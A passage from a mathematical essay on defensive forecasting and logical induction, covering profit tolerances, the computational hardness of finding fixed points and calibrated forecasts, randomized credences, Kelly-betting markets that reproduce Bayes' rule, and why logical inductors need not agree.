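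A steeper policy narrows the range of acceptable credences. If the bettor trades 80 − 100p shares with the same cap, the safe credence is still 0.8, but the acceptable range shrinks to about 0.7995 to 0.8001. The policy is ten times as steep, and the range is about a tenth as wide. As a policy gets closer to an abrupt jump from buying to selling, the forecaster needs more precise credences, and if the policy actually jumps, no credence works.

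### Why the tolerance must shrink

If the forecaster tolerates a profit of at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n, the bettor's total profit after N days is at most

$$\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \cdots + \frac{1}{2^N} = 1 - \frac{1}{2^N} < 1$$

in every world.

A constant tolerance gives no such limit. Suppose the bettor with the capped policy trades in a new claim every day, and someone proves each claim the next day. The forecaster tries fractions in the same order as before.

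| Day | Credence with halving tolerance | Bettor's total gain (dollars) | Credence with constant tolerance of 1/8 | Bettor's total gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 3/4 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.625 | 3/4 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.750 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.750 | 4/5 is never reached; 3/4 again | 0.500 |
| 100 | 4/5 | 0.750 | 3/4 | 12.500 |

With the constant tolerance, the bettor buys half a share at 75 cents every day. It never risks more than 37.5 cents and gains 12.5 cents a day forever, which is exploitation. With the halving tolerance, the bettor makes no trades from day 4 onward.

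Tolerating a small constant profit does not solve the problem, especially when the forecaster faces a weighted combination of many traders. The copies of the tenth trader on TradingFirm's list have a total weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>. If that trader never trades more than one share, its weighted daily profit is always below a tenth of a cent. A permanent tolerance of 1 cent would let it profit every day.

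The tolerances only need to have a finite sum, however, so they do not have to halve. A tolerance of 1/n dollars on day n shrinks too slowly, because its total grows without limit, reaching about 9.79 dollars after 10,000 days. A tolerance of 1/n² dollars shrinks fast enough, because its total never exceeds 1.65 dollars.

The choice of tolerance greatly affects how long the search takes. Suppose the bettor trades 1 − 2p² shares in some claim on day 30. With a tolerance of 1/30², the search by increasing denominator stops at 12/17 after checking fewer than 100 fractions. With a tolerance of 2<sup>−30</sup>, about a billionth of a dollar, it stops at 13,860/19,601 after checking more than 100 million. The halving schedule keeps the proof short, but its tolerances are much smaller than safety requires.

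Defensive forecasting can be more lenient still, because it aims for small average errors and not a bounded total profit. In that method's error bound, the squared length of the list of errors already grows by up to M² a round. If the bettor's profit in each round may be as large as ε, the expansion gains a term of at most 2ε, and the average error after T rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 2\varepsilon}{T}}.$$

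With M = 1 and a constant tolerance of 1 dollar, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.017 instead of 0.01, and the error still tends to zero. The bettor's total profit may grow without limit, but the stakes grow with the forecaster's past errors, so a dollar a round is small compared with what the bettor could win from badly chosen forecasts.

### A small profit does not mean a nearly exact answer

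Suppose a bettor trades (0.5 − p)³ shares at price p. The only safe credence is 0.5. At a credence of 0.3, the bettor buys 0.2³ = 0.008 shares and gains at most 0.008 × 0.7 = 0.0056 dollars. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore accepts 0.3, along with every other credence from about 0.26 to 0.74. The search by increasing denominator happens to return 1/2, but a search that tried 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would return 0.3.

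The size of the bets matters for the same reason. If a bettor divides every trade by 1,000, the exact safe credences stay the same, but each profit is a thousandth of what it was. A forecaster with a fixed tolerance may then accept credences she would have rejected before.

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, study this distinction for functions in general. A point is *almost fixed* if the function barely moves it, and *near a fixed point* if a true fixed point lies close by. They compare an almost fixed point to a physical system whose forces nearly cancel even though it is far from its equilibrium.

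Etessami and Yannakakis's main examples are Nash equilibria, which are fixed points of a certain function. In a Nash equilibrium, each player picks moves at random with probabilities such that no player could gain on average by changing their own. They show that in some three-player games, the players can choose probabilities that nobody could gain more than a doubly exponentially small amount by changing, such as 1/2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, yet some probability is still wrong by almost 1. This can't happen in two-player games, because a tolerance with a moderate number of digits always guarantees that the players are close to a true equilibrium.

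Repeated squaring shows how a betting policy can have the same problem. Suppose a bettor trades in eleven claims:

- In the first claim, the bettor trades 1/2 − p<sub>1</sub> shares.
- In each of the next nine, the bettor trades the square of the previous claim's price minus the claim's own price.
- In the last, the bettor trades p<sub>10</sub> × (0.9 − p<sub>11</sub>) shares.

The first ten safe credences are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, down to 2<sup>−512</sup>. The safe credence in the last claim is 0.9. But the bettor's trade in that claim is tiny, so if the forecaster posts 0 for it and the safe credences for the others, the most the bettor can gain is less than 10<sup>−154</sup> dollars. Even if the forecaster's tolerance halves every day, she could keep posting 0 for more than 500 days.

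Finding a point near a true fixed point can be much harder than finding one that is almost fixed. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that in three-player games, estimating even one equilibrium probability to within any constant below 1/2 is at least as hard as the *square-root sum problem*. That problem is to decide whether the square roots of given whole numbers add up to more than another given number. When they wrote, it had been open since the 1970s whether a program could solve it in polynomial time, or even check a proposed solution that fast. They prove a similar result for markets, where it can be hard to tell whether a good's only equilibrium price is close to 0 or close to 1.

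A forecaster who only wants to avoid losing money can ignore this difficulty, because her guarantee depends on the bettor's profit, not on how close her credences are to a fixed point. The difficulty matters to someone who wants to interpret the fixed point itself, for example as the price a group of traders would settle on.

### From one claim to many

For one claim, repeated halving is much faster than trying fractions. Perdomo and Recht note that halving takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) evaluations of the policy to bring the bettor's trade below ε, if the policy isn't too steep. Against the bettor who trades 1 − 2p² shares, about 30 halvings replace the 100 million fractions.

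Halving works because the direction of the trade at the midpoint shows which half contains a safe credence. With two claims, the trade at the center of the square of possible credences doesn't rule out any quarter of it, since the bettor's trade in each claim may depend on both prices. A grid search soon becomes impractical as the number of claims grows. With prices in whole cents, there are 101 possible credences for one claim, about 10,000 pairs for two, and more than 10<sup>20</sup> lists for ten.

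Herbert Scarf's algorithm, which Yannakakis describes, is a more systematic way to find almost fixed points. Suppose a continuous function moves points within a triangle, where each point has three coordinates that add up to 1. Scarf's method divides the triangle into many small ones and labels each corner with the number (1, 2 or 3) of a coordinate that the function reduces there. It then searches for a small triangle with all three labels, where the function reduces a different coordinate at each corner. The corners are close together, so by continuity no coordinate can increase much anywhere in the small triangle. Because the coordinates add up to 1, none can decrease much either, so every point there is almost fixed.

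To find such a triangle, the algorithm enters from the boundary through an edge with the labels 1 and 2. If the third corner is labeled 3, the search is over. Otherwise exactly one other edge has the labels 1 and 2, and the algorithm leaves through it. The path can't visit the same triangle twice, so it must end at a triangle with all three labels. In more dimensions, the path can be exponentially long. Yannakakis cites a proof that every method that only evaluates the function at chosen points takes exponential time in the worst case. The forecaster can also read the bettor's formula, so she isn't limited to such methods.

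Whether reading the formula helps enough depends on how hard it is to solve a class of problems called *PPAD*, which Christos Papadimitriou defined using paths like Scarf's. Each step along such a path is easy to compute, but the path may be exponentially long. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in PPAD, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. Researchers widely believe that no such method exists.

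### Why finding tolerated credences is as hard as finding fixed points

A forecaster who could quickly answer every policy could also solve these problems. If f is a continuous function from the cube of price lists to itself, the exact safe credences against a bettor who trades f(p) − p are the fixed points of f. A similar link holds for tolerated credences. The list f(p) is a point in the cube, so it is a weighted average of the corners, which are the possible worlds. With these weights, the bettor's average profit is |f(p) − p|². In the most profitable world the bettor must do at least as well as the average, so

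$$\max_w\ (f(p)-p)\cdot(w-p) \ \ge\ |f(p)-p|^2.$$

If the forecaster finds credences with a maximum profit of at most ε, then f moves them by a distance of at most √ε. With a tolerance of 0.0001, for example, f moves them by at most 0.01. The credences are an approximate fixed point of f, but they may be far from a true one.

Suppose f takes prices r for rain and v for wind to v and 1 − r, which is a quarter turn around the center of the square. At credences of 0.5 and 0.6, f gives 0.6 and 0.5, so the bettor buys 0.1 shares of rain and sells 0.1 shares of wind. The maximum profit is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 dollars. The inequality holds because the squared distance is 0.02, well below 0.11.

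Conversely, suppose that for a given policy the price adjustment from the Fixed Point Lemma moves each price by at most δ. Then for each claim, either the bettor trades at most δ shares or clipping has cut the adjustment short, in which case the bettor is buying at a price within δ of 1 or selling at a price within δ of 0. The bettor's gain on each claim is therefore at most δ times the larger of 1 and the number of shares traded. Apart from these factors, finding tolerated credences and finding almost fixed points are the same problem.

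The problem is hard even for simple policies. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under standard assumptions about computation, no polynomial-time method finds a single approximate solution when the policy is a linear function of the prices, even if the tolerance is a constant. A logical inductor's policies are generally more complicated than linear functions.

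Some policies are easy despite having many claims. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) covers one such class. In betting terms, the *Minty condition* requires a fixed list of probabilities z with

$$Q(p)\cdot(z-p) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The left side is the bettor's expected profit if z gives the true probabilities. A policy meets the condition if someone whose opinion stays at z would never consider its bets unfavorable. The capped policy meets it with z = 0.8, and the bettor who buys rain when wind is expensive and sells wind when rain is expensive meets it with z = 0.5 for both. But the sum of two such policies may not meet it. When the price is between the two bettors' opinions, one buys while the other sells, and their combined trade can switch direction several times as the price rises. So the condition doesn't make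 the search easy for a forecaster who combines many traders.

### The cost of calibration with many outcomes

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show that when each event has many possible outcomes, a forecaster can't in general avoid this problem by answering only the policies that defensive forecasting uses to produce calibrated forecasts. Weak calibration, much like smooth calibration, gives nearby forecasts similar weight. Hazan and Kakade measure its error by averaging over rounds at each point of a fine grid of forecasts, then adding up the averages.

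They prove their result by using a calibrated forecaster to compute a Nash equilibrium. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and each has d possible moves. In every round:

1. The forecaster predicts the probability of each pair of moves.
2. Each player chooses a good response to the forecast of the other player's move. To make the responses continuous, each player averages the best responses to many slightly different forecasts.
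3. The players draw their moves at random from these responses, and the forecaster sees the result.

If the forecasts are calibrated, the forecast in a typical round is close to the probabilities that the players actually use, which are their responses to that forecast. Each player is therefore responding well to what the other is doing, so their behavior is an approximate equilibrium. A round picked at random gives such an equilibrium with probability greater than 1/2.

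Suppose that for every precision ε some method achieved a calibration error of ε<sup>c</sup>, for some constant c > 0, in total time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of outcomes. Randomized programs could then solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, which Hazan and Kakade consider unlikely. Their result doesn't affect yes-or-no events, for which repeated halving is fast. It also concerns only the worst case, so easier forecasting problems may have fast methods.

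Foster and Hart see this as part of a wider division between forecasting methods that use fixed points and those that use von Neumann's minimax theorem:

| | Fixed-point methods | Minimax methods |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | One definite forecast | A random draw |
| Calibration | Continuous, with nearby forecasts treated alike | Ordinary, with each forecast treated separately |
| Calculation | In PPAD, with no known polynomial-time method | Linear programming |
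| Repeated games in which players respond to the forecasts | Close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds | Average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players may coordinate through shared signals |

The division disappears for yes-or-no events, where both approaches reduce to the intermediate value theorem. Randomizing also doesn't always avoid fixed points. If the forecaster wants to randomize only among forecasts that are close together, Foster and Hart use a fixed point to choose them.

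Their minimax method also scales poorly with the number of claims. It solves a linear program, which can be done efficiently relative to the program's size, but the program has one variable for each point on a grid of forecasts, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of claims.

### Random credences without a grid

Zhang and colleagues remove the need for a grid. They start from the *variational inequality* problem, which is to find one point p such that Q(p)·(z − p) is at most zero for every z in a given set (they write it with the opposite sign). For credences, this is the safety condition. In an *expected variational inequality*, the forecaster instead looks for a random choice of p with

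$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q(p)\cdot(z-p)\,\bigr] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The expectation is over her random draw, and ε is the average profit she tolerates. They prove that she can find such a random choice in time polynomial in the number of claims and in log(1/ε), even if the policy jumps. If it does jump, there may be no solution for ε = 0, as with the bettor who buys below 0.5 and sells at 0.5 or above.

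The policy on rain and wind gives a simple example. The bettor trades p<sub>wind</sub> − 0.5 shares of rain and 0.5 − p<sub>rain</sub> shares of wind. A forecaster who corrects one price at a time goes around the four corners of the square forever. But if she picks one of these corners at random, with equal probabilities, her expected loss is exactly zero:

| Credences in rain and wind | Profit if neither happens | Profit if only rain | Profit if only wind | Profit if both |
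|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Something similar works for every bounded policy. The forecaster starts with any credences p<sub>1</sub> and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction of the bettor's trade, clipping to keep them between 0 and 1:

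$$p_{k+1} = \text{clip}\bigl(p_k + \eta\, Q(p_k)\bigr).$$

After K steps, she picks one of p<sub>1</sub>, ..., p<sub>K</sub> at random. To see why this is safe, take any world w. Clipping never moves a point farther from w, so

$$|p_{k+1}-w|^2 \ \le\ |p_k-w|^2 - 2\eta\, Q(p_k)\cdot(w-p_k) + \eta^2\,|Q(p_k)|^2.$$

Whenever the bettor would profit in w, the step tends to move the credences toward w, and the squared distance can't fall below zero. It is at most n at the start, where n is the number of claims. If the list of trades never has a length of more than M, adding up the inequalities over all K steps gives

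$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(p_k)\cdot(w-p_k) \ \le\ \frac{n}{2\eta K} + \frac{\eta M^2}{2}.$$

With the best step size, the right side is M√(n/K). For ten claims, M = 1 and a tolerance of 1 cent, 100,000 steps are enough, whereas a grid of whole cents has more than 10<sup>20</sup> points. She needs only the credences' average performance, so it doesn't matter if they circle forever.

A faster method adapts Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden's algorithm for correlated equilibria. It searches for a list of probabilities z that would give the bettor an expected profit of at least ε whatever prices the forecaster posts. No such list exists, because the forecaster could post z itself, making the expected profit Q(z)·(z − z) = 0. Each time the method tries some z, the option of posting z rules out that list and a large part of the remaining search space. After enough attempts almost nothing is left,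 and the forecaster chooses at random among the lists tried, with suitable weights. The number of attempts grows with log(1/ε), whereas the small-step method needs a number proportional to 1/ε².

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, use these methods to forecast outcomes with many dimensions. In one example, the forecaster predicts each day's rainfall in all 50 US states. She gives a joint distribution over 51 possible rainfall patterns, so she also predicts how rain in one state correlates with rain in another. Her forecasts pass a chosen family of tests, including tests of these correlations, with average errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T days. She can use the same tolerance every day, for the reason given earlier.

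The total computing time depends heavily on the method. For an average error of at most ε, Farina and Perdomo prove worst-case bounds that grow like 1/ε<sup>12</sup> with small steps and roughly like 1/ε<sup>4</sup> with the faster method. Halving ε therefore multiplies the first bound by 4,096 and the second by about 16.

This doesn't contradict the hardness result for weak calibration, because the two results use different measures of error. Hazan and Kakade sum errors over a grid of forecasts. Farina and Perdomo point out that with this sum, the number of rounds alone can be exponential in a power of 1/ε. Their own guarantee bounds the error on each test separately, and it can cover infinitely many tests of bounded size.

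Random credences are safe only if the outcome doesn't depend on the draw. The theory of expected variational inequalities shows how much harder the search becomes when we relax this condition. Suppose the outcome may respond to the posted credences p, so that some function φ(p) replaces the fixed z in the inequality. Zhang and colleagues prove that the forecaster can still find a suitable random choice in polynomial time if she guards against every linear φ. Linear responses include a bank whose probability of failure rises in proportion to the forecast. If she must also guard against quadratic responses, the problem is as hard as any in PPAD. If she must guard against every possible response, randomizing no longer helps, and the problem is in general equivalent to finding one safe list of credences.

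## Which credences the construction produces

The credences the construction produces depend on the betting policy. The forecaster has to post 1 against the earlier bettor who buys four shares at any price, whether the claim is about rain in a desert or the next toss of a coin. As Vovk and colleagues point out, a policy that ignores the price and always trades something can only lead to 0 or 1. The forecaster has to post 0.6 against a bettor who trades as if a share were worth 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the fixed point as the trader's "fair prices".

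The forecaster's 0.6 is only as good a forecast as the bettor's knowledge of the weather allows, because facts about the weather can affect her credence only through the bettor's policy. They do so, for example, when the bettor's trades depend on past outcomes or on today's air pressure.

When several bettors trade, the safe credence also depends on how strongly each one reacts to the price. The earlier pair, who trade 0.9 − p and 0.3 − p shares, have trades that sum to zero at p = 0.6. If the first bettor trades three times as much, the total becomes 3 − 4p and the safe credence rises to 0.75, although neither bettor has changed their estimate.

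### Several safe credences for one policy

A bettor who buys more as the price rises, like the earlier one who trades p − 0.6 shares, can leave the forecaster with several safe credences. The table shows the results for a bettor who trades p − 1/2 shares.

| Credence posted | Shares traded | Profit if true (dollars) | Profit if false (dollars) | Maximum profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sell 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
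| 0.25 | sell 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | buy 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | buy 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Three credences are exactly safe, and different published procedures choose different ones:

| Procedure | How it searches | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the 2005 proof by Vovk and colleagues | Takes a price at which the bettor trades nothing, if there is one | 0.5 |
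| Ten halvings, as in their simulation | Keeps the lower half unless the bettor buys at the midpoint | about 0.0005 |
| Search routine of Perdomo and Recht (2025) | Tries 1, then 0, then looks for a price with no trade | 1 |
| MarketMaker, if its list of fractions starts with 0 | Takes the first credence within the tolerance | 0 |

So one forecaster is certain that the claim is true, another is certain that it is false, and a third is undecided, all because of the order in which they checked the prices. Safety from this bettor gives no reason to prefer any of the three. Nobody trades at 0.5, so a forecaster can make money only at the extremes, and only when her certainty is wrong. She gains 50 cents with a credence of 0 if the claim is true, or with a credence of 1 if it is false.

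If a bettor declares that they will not trade, every credence is safe. The routine that Perdomo and Recht describe then returns 1, because it accepts 1 whenever the bettor would not sell at 1. The Fixed Point Lemma gives credence 0 to any untraded claim. If a bettor would instead buy below 40 cents, sell above 60 cents and do nothing in between, every credence from 0.4 to 0.6 is safe.

### When only one credence is safe

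For a single claim, exactly one credence is safe if the bettor's demand is continuous and falls strictly as the price rises. Such a bettor makes no trade at one price at most. If there is such a price, they buy at every lower price and sell at every higher one, so it is the only safe credence. If they buy at every price, only 1 is safe, and if they sell at every price, only 0 is. The sum of several such demands also falls as the price rises, so a group of these bettors also has only one safe credence.

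With several claims, it is not enough for the demand for each claim to fall as its own price rises. Suppose a bettor trades the following amounts of rain and wind:

$$Q_{\text{rain}} = 2(p_{\text{wind}} - 0.5) - (p_{\text{rain}} - 0.5), \qquad Q_{\text{wind}} = 2(p_{\text{rain}} - 0.5) - (p_{\text{wind}} - 0.5).$$

With both prices at 1, the bettor buys half a share of each claim for a dollar a share, which is safe. With both at 0, the bettor gives away half a share of each, which is also safe, and so are two prices of 0.5. A condition that does guarantee a single answer is that for any two different price lists p and r,

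$$\bigl(Q(p)-Q(r)\bigr)\cdot(p-r) < 0.$$

To see why, suppose that p and r were both safe. Any price list is a weighted average of worlds, so a bettor who can't profit in any world at prices p has

$$Q(p)\cdot(r-p) \le 0, \qquad\text{and likewise}\qquad Q(r)\cdot(p-r) \le 0.$$

Adding these gives (Q(p) − Q(r))·(r − p) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the earlier bettor who buys rain when wind is expensive and sells wind when rain is expensive has only one pair of safe credences, even though the product is always zero for that policy.

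Barbu and Lay (2011), in *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification*, prove a similar result for a market whose participants are computer programs that classify data. Each program has a budget and a betting function, which gives the fraction of the budget it will spend on each possible answer at each price. Exactly one set of prices balances the market if the functions are continuous, every program would spend something on an answer that costs nothing, each program buys fewer shares as the price rises, and at least one program bets at every set of prices. A program that spends a fixed sum regardless of the price meets the third condition, because a fixed sum buys fewer shares at a higher price.

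### Bettors who maximize expected log wealth

Falling demand guarantees that there is one safe credence, but it doesn't determine how that credence combines the bettors' opinions. For one well-known kind of bettor, the safe credence is the one Bayes' rule would give.

Suppose a bettor has wealth w and believes that a claim has probability b. If they buy q shares at price p, they will have w + q(1 − p) dollars if the claim is true and w − qp dollars if it is false. A bettor who maximizes their expected wealth would stake everything on any favorable bet, and after enough bets would almost certainly be broke. One who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth chooses q to maximize

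$$b\ln\bigl(w+q(1-p)\bigr) + (1-b)\ln(w-qp).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b(1-p)(w-qp) = (1-b)\,p\,\bigl(w+q(1-p)\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{w(b-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

This is known as *Kelly betting*, and in the long run it almost certainly makes a bettor richer than any other way of betting on the same beliefs. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out what happens when everyone in a market bets like this. The trades grow without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1, so the policy is not continuous on the whole interval. But if every belief lies strictly between 0 and 1, everyone buys when the price is close to 0 and sells when it is close to 1, so there is still a price in between at which the trades balance. Each bettor's demand falls with the price, so there is only one such price. Setting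 the sum of the trades to zero gives

$$\sum_i w_i(b_i-p) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The credence is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

This formula agrees with an example from Abram Demski. One bettor has 70 cents and is certain a claim is true, and another has 30 cents and is certain it is false. The weighted average of their beliefs is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. At a price of 70 cents per share, the first bettor buys 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.21 = 1 share and the second sells 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.21 = 1 share. The buyer spends all 70 cents, and the seller's 30 cents plus the 70 cents from the sale exactly cover the dollar the seller will owe if the claim is true.

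Once the outcome is known, a bettor's new wealth is

$$w + (1-p)\,q = w\,\frac{b}{p} \ \text{ if true}, \qquad w - p\,q = w\,\frac{1-b}{1-p} \ \text{ if false.}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule. Let the total wealth be 1, and treat each bettor's wealth as the prior probability that this bettor's belief is the right one. Then p is the overall probability of the claim, and wb/p is the posterior probability that the bettor is right after the claim comes true. For two bettors who start with 50 cents each and keep betting on the same kind of event, the first round goes as follows:

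| | Wealth of bettor with belief 0.6 | Wealth of bettor with belief 0.2 | Credence for the round that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| If the event happens | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| If it does not happen | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Neither bettor learns anything. The credence responds to evidence only because money moves from one to the other.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such bettors with equal starting wealth and beliefs chosen at random between 0 and 1. The price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened. After it had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior. The mean of that posterior is 11/17, the forecast Laplace's rule gives. A forecaster who defends herself against these bettors therefore roughly follows Laplace's rule, while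 one who defends herself against the K29 policy follows K29. As the 2005 simulation showed, those two rules can give very different forecasts from the same data.

The result also guarantees some accuracy. Measure a forecast's *log loss* by −ln of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If L is the market's total loss and L<sub>i</sub> is the total loss of bettor i's beliefs, then bettor i's wealth after any number of rounds is w<sub>i</sub>e<sup>L − L<sub>i</sub></sup>. This can't exceed the total wealth of 1, so

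$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

If 100 bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total loss never exceeds the best bettor's by more than about 4.6, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. But this guarantee is of little use if all the bettors are poor forecasters.

Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, reach Bayes' rule from the forecaster's side. They imagine a bettor for each of several experts, whose money W<sub>i</sub> grows by a factor of b<sub>i</sub>/p if the claim is true and (1 − b<sub>i</sub>)/(1 − p) if it is false. To stop the bettors' total from growing, the forecaster needs

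$$\sum_i W_i\,\frac{b_i}{p} \le \sum_i W_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i W_i\,\frac{1-b_i}{1-p} \le \sum_i W_i.$$

The first inequality means that p is at least the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, and the second means that p is at most that average, so the Bayesian forecast is the only safe one. Chernov and Vovk also let experts abstain when a question is outside their specialty. The forecaster then averages over the other experts, and an expert who abstains keeps the same weight.

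### The same beliefs with other betting rules

The credences follow Bayes' rule because of how these bettors manage their money, and bettors who had the same beliefs but staked differently could produce other credences. Many gamblers use *fractional Kelly betting*, staking only a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with the belief λb + (1 − λ)p, as if the bettor partly trusted the market. The price is then an average of the bettors' own beliefs weighted by λ times wealth, so more cautious bettors have less influence on it. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, the price stayed much more volatile than the observed frequency. It closely followed a weighted frequency in which each round counted 4 percent less than the next, though Beygelzimer and colleagues chose that figure by hand to fit the data.

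Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, compare Kelly bettors with bettors who maximize their expected wealth. Expected-wealth maximizers put all their money on the claim if they think its probability is above the price, and all of it against the claim if they think it is below. If the price equals their estimate, they will accept any amount, so their policy is set-valued. If these bettors all have the same wealth, the price settles at a value p such that a fraction p of them think the claim's probability is above p.

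Airiau and colleagues suppose that the two possible answers start out equally likely, and that each bettor has seen one private clue, independent of the others, and knows how reliable it is. In an example with five bettors who have a dollar each, three have clues that favor the claim and are right 65 percent of the time, and two have clues that count against it and are right 99 percent of the time. Their beliefs in the claim are then 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.01 and 0.01.

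| How the credence comes about | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Bettors maximize expected wealth | 0.60 |
| Bettors maximize expected log wealth | 0.39 |
| One person sees all five clues and applies Bayes' rule | 0.0007 |

When bettors maximize expected wealth, the price is above one half whenever most of them think the claim is more likely than not, so the market agrees with a majority vote. When they are Kelly bettors, people with strong beliefs have more influence on the price, which in this case favors the right answer but is still far from what the evidence supports. The Kelly market treats the five beliefs as rival hypotheses, one of which may be correct, but the five clues are separate pieces of evidence that should be added together.

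Barbu and Lay show that the betting functions can be chosen in many ways. If every program spends a fixed fraction of its budget, divided among the answers in proportion to its own probabilities, the price is the average of the programs' probabilities, weighted by budget. A random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, is a market of this kind in which every tree has the same budget. With another family of betting functions, the logarithm of the odds implied by the price is a weighted sum of the inputs, which is a form of logistic regression. These prices can be useful when the participants have learned something from data. In a test on CT scans, such a market detected 81.2 percent of lymph nodes at three false alarms per scan, compared with 79.6 percent for the method that had supplied its classifiers.

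### When the credences are coherent

A single betting policy need not produce coherent credences. For example, a bettor who trades 10 × (0.3 − p) shares of both rain and no rain makes the forecaster post 0.3 for each. To get coherent credences, the forecaster needs a bettor who exploits incoherent ones, such as one who makes the trade in de Finetti's proof, which is toward the nearest coherent credences. Credences are safe against that bettor if and only if they are coherent.

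That bettor's profit at credences p is at least the squared distance to the nearest coherent point c. If the forecaster accepts a maximum profit of e, then

$$|c-p|^2 \le e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |c-p| \le \sqrt e.$$

A tolerance of 1 cent keeps her credences within 0.1 of coherence. For example, it allows credences of 0.57 in rain and 0.57 in no rain, which are about 0.099 away from the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5. With a tolerance of 2<sup>−n</sup> on day n, her credences are within 0.001 of coherence from day 20 onward. In this case a small profit does mean a nearly exact answer, but only in the sense that her credences are close to some coherent ones. The policy does not favor any coherent credences over others.

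Other bettors can spoil this. Suppose that the bettor who enforces coherence and the one who trades 10 × (0.3 − p) shares of each claim are both in the market. If both claims cost a, their combined trade in each is

$$\frac{1-2a}{2} + 10\,(0.3-a),$$

which is zero at a = 0.318. The credences add up to only 0.64. In every consistent world, the first bettor gains 6.6 cents from the second, and the forecaster breaks even. If the first bettor trades 100 times as much, a rises to 0.482, which is closer to coherence but still short of it.

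In logical induction, budgets solve this problem over time. The second bettor loses 6.6 cents a round by keeping the prices incoherent, and once their money is gone, nobody opposes the first bettor. Because this takes time, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the credences are coherent in the limit. On any particular day, the credences of two mutually exclusive claims may add up to more than 1. A forecaster who knows which worlds are consistent can ensure coherence every day by restricting her search to coherent credences.

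### Logical inductors that disagree

Requiring credences to withstand every efficient trader narrows the choice much more than requiring them to withstand one, but it still allows more than one set of credences. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a claim, the credence in it must converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and whoever builds the logical inductor can choose that value.

Suppose the designer wants 0.3. In addition to TradingFirm's combined policy, the designer includes an extra trader who trades 0.3 − p<sub>n</sub> shares of the claim on day n, where p<sub>n</sub> is that day's credence. The forecaster's tolerances keep the combined gain below 1 dollar in every world, and TradingFirm never loses more than 2 dollars in a consistent one. The extra trader's gain is therefore at most 3 dollars, whether the claim is true or false. If the claim had probability 0.3, this trader's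 expected gain would be

$$\sum_n (0.3-p_n)(0.3-p_n) = \sum_n (0.3-p_n)^2.$$

The average of two numbers that are at most 3 is also at most 3, so this sum stays bounded, and p<sub>n</sub> must approach 0.3. The extra trader's gain is limited in both cases and the average is never negative, so the trader can't lose more than 7 dollars in either. TradingFirm can therefore gain at most 8 dollars, so no efficient trader exploits the forecaster, and the result is still a logical inductor. The same argument works for 0.9 in place of 0.3.

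Two logical inductors can also disagree about claims that have a definite answer, and their average can be worse than either. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example in reply to a question from the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. Let the first inductor be any logical inductor, and for each day n take a sentence that is true exactly when this inductor's credence in it on day n is below 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the credences in such sentences approach 0.5, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. (For sentences with a threshold of 0.8, they approach 0.8.)

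The second inductor faces traders with more computing time, enough to calculate the first one's credences and determine whether each sentence is true. Its credences therefore approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. No ordinary efficient trader can exploit it either, so both are logical inductors. The average of their credences approaches 0.75 for the true sentences and 0.25 for the false ones, so a trader can tell from these prices which sentences are true. The trader exploits the average by buying the true sentences at about 75 cents, selling the false ones at about 25 cents and waiting for each bet to settle, which gains roughly 25 cents a time. By contrast, an average of coherent credences is always coherent.

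### Whether classical probability was an assumption

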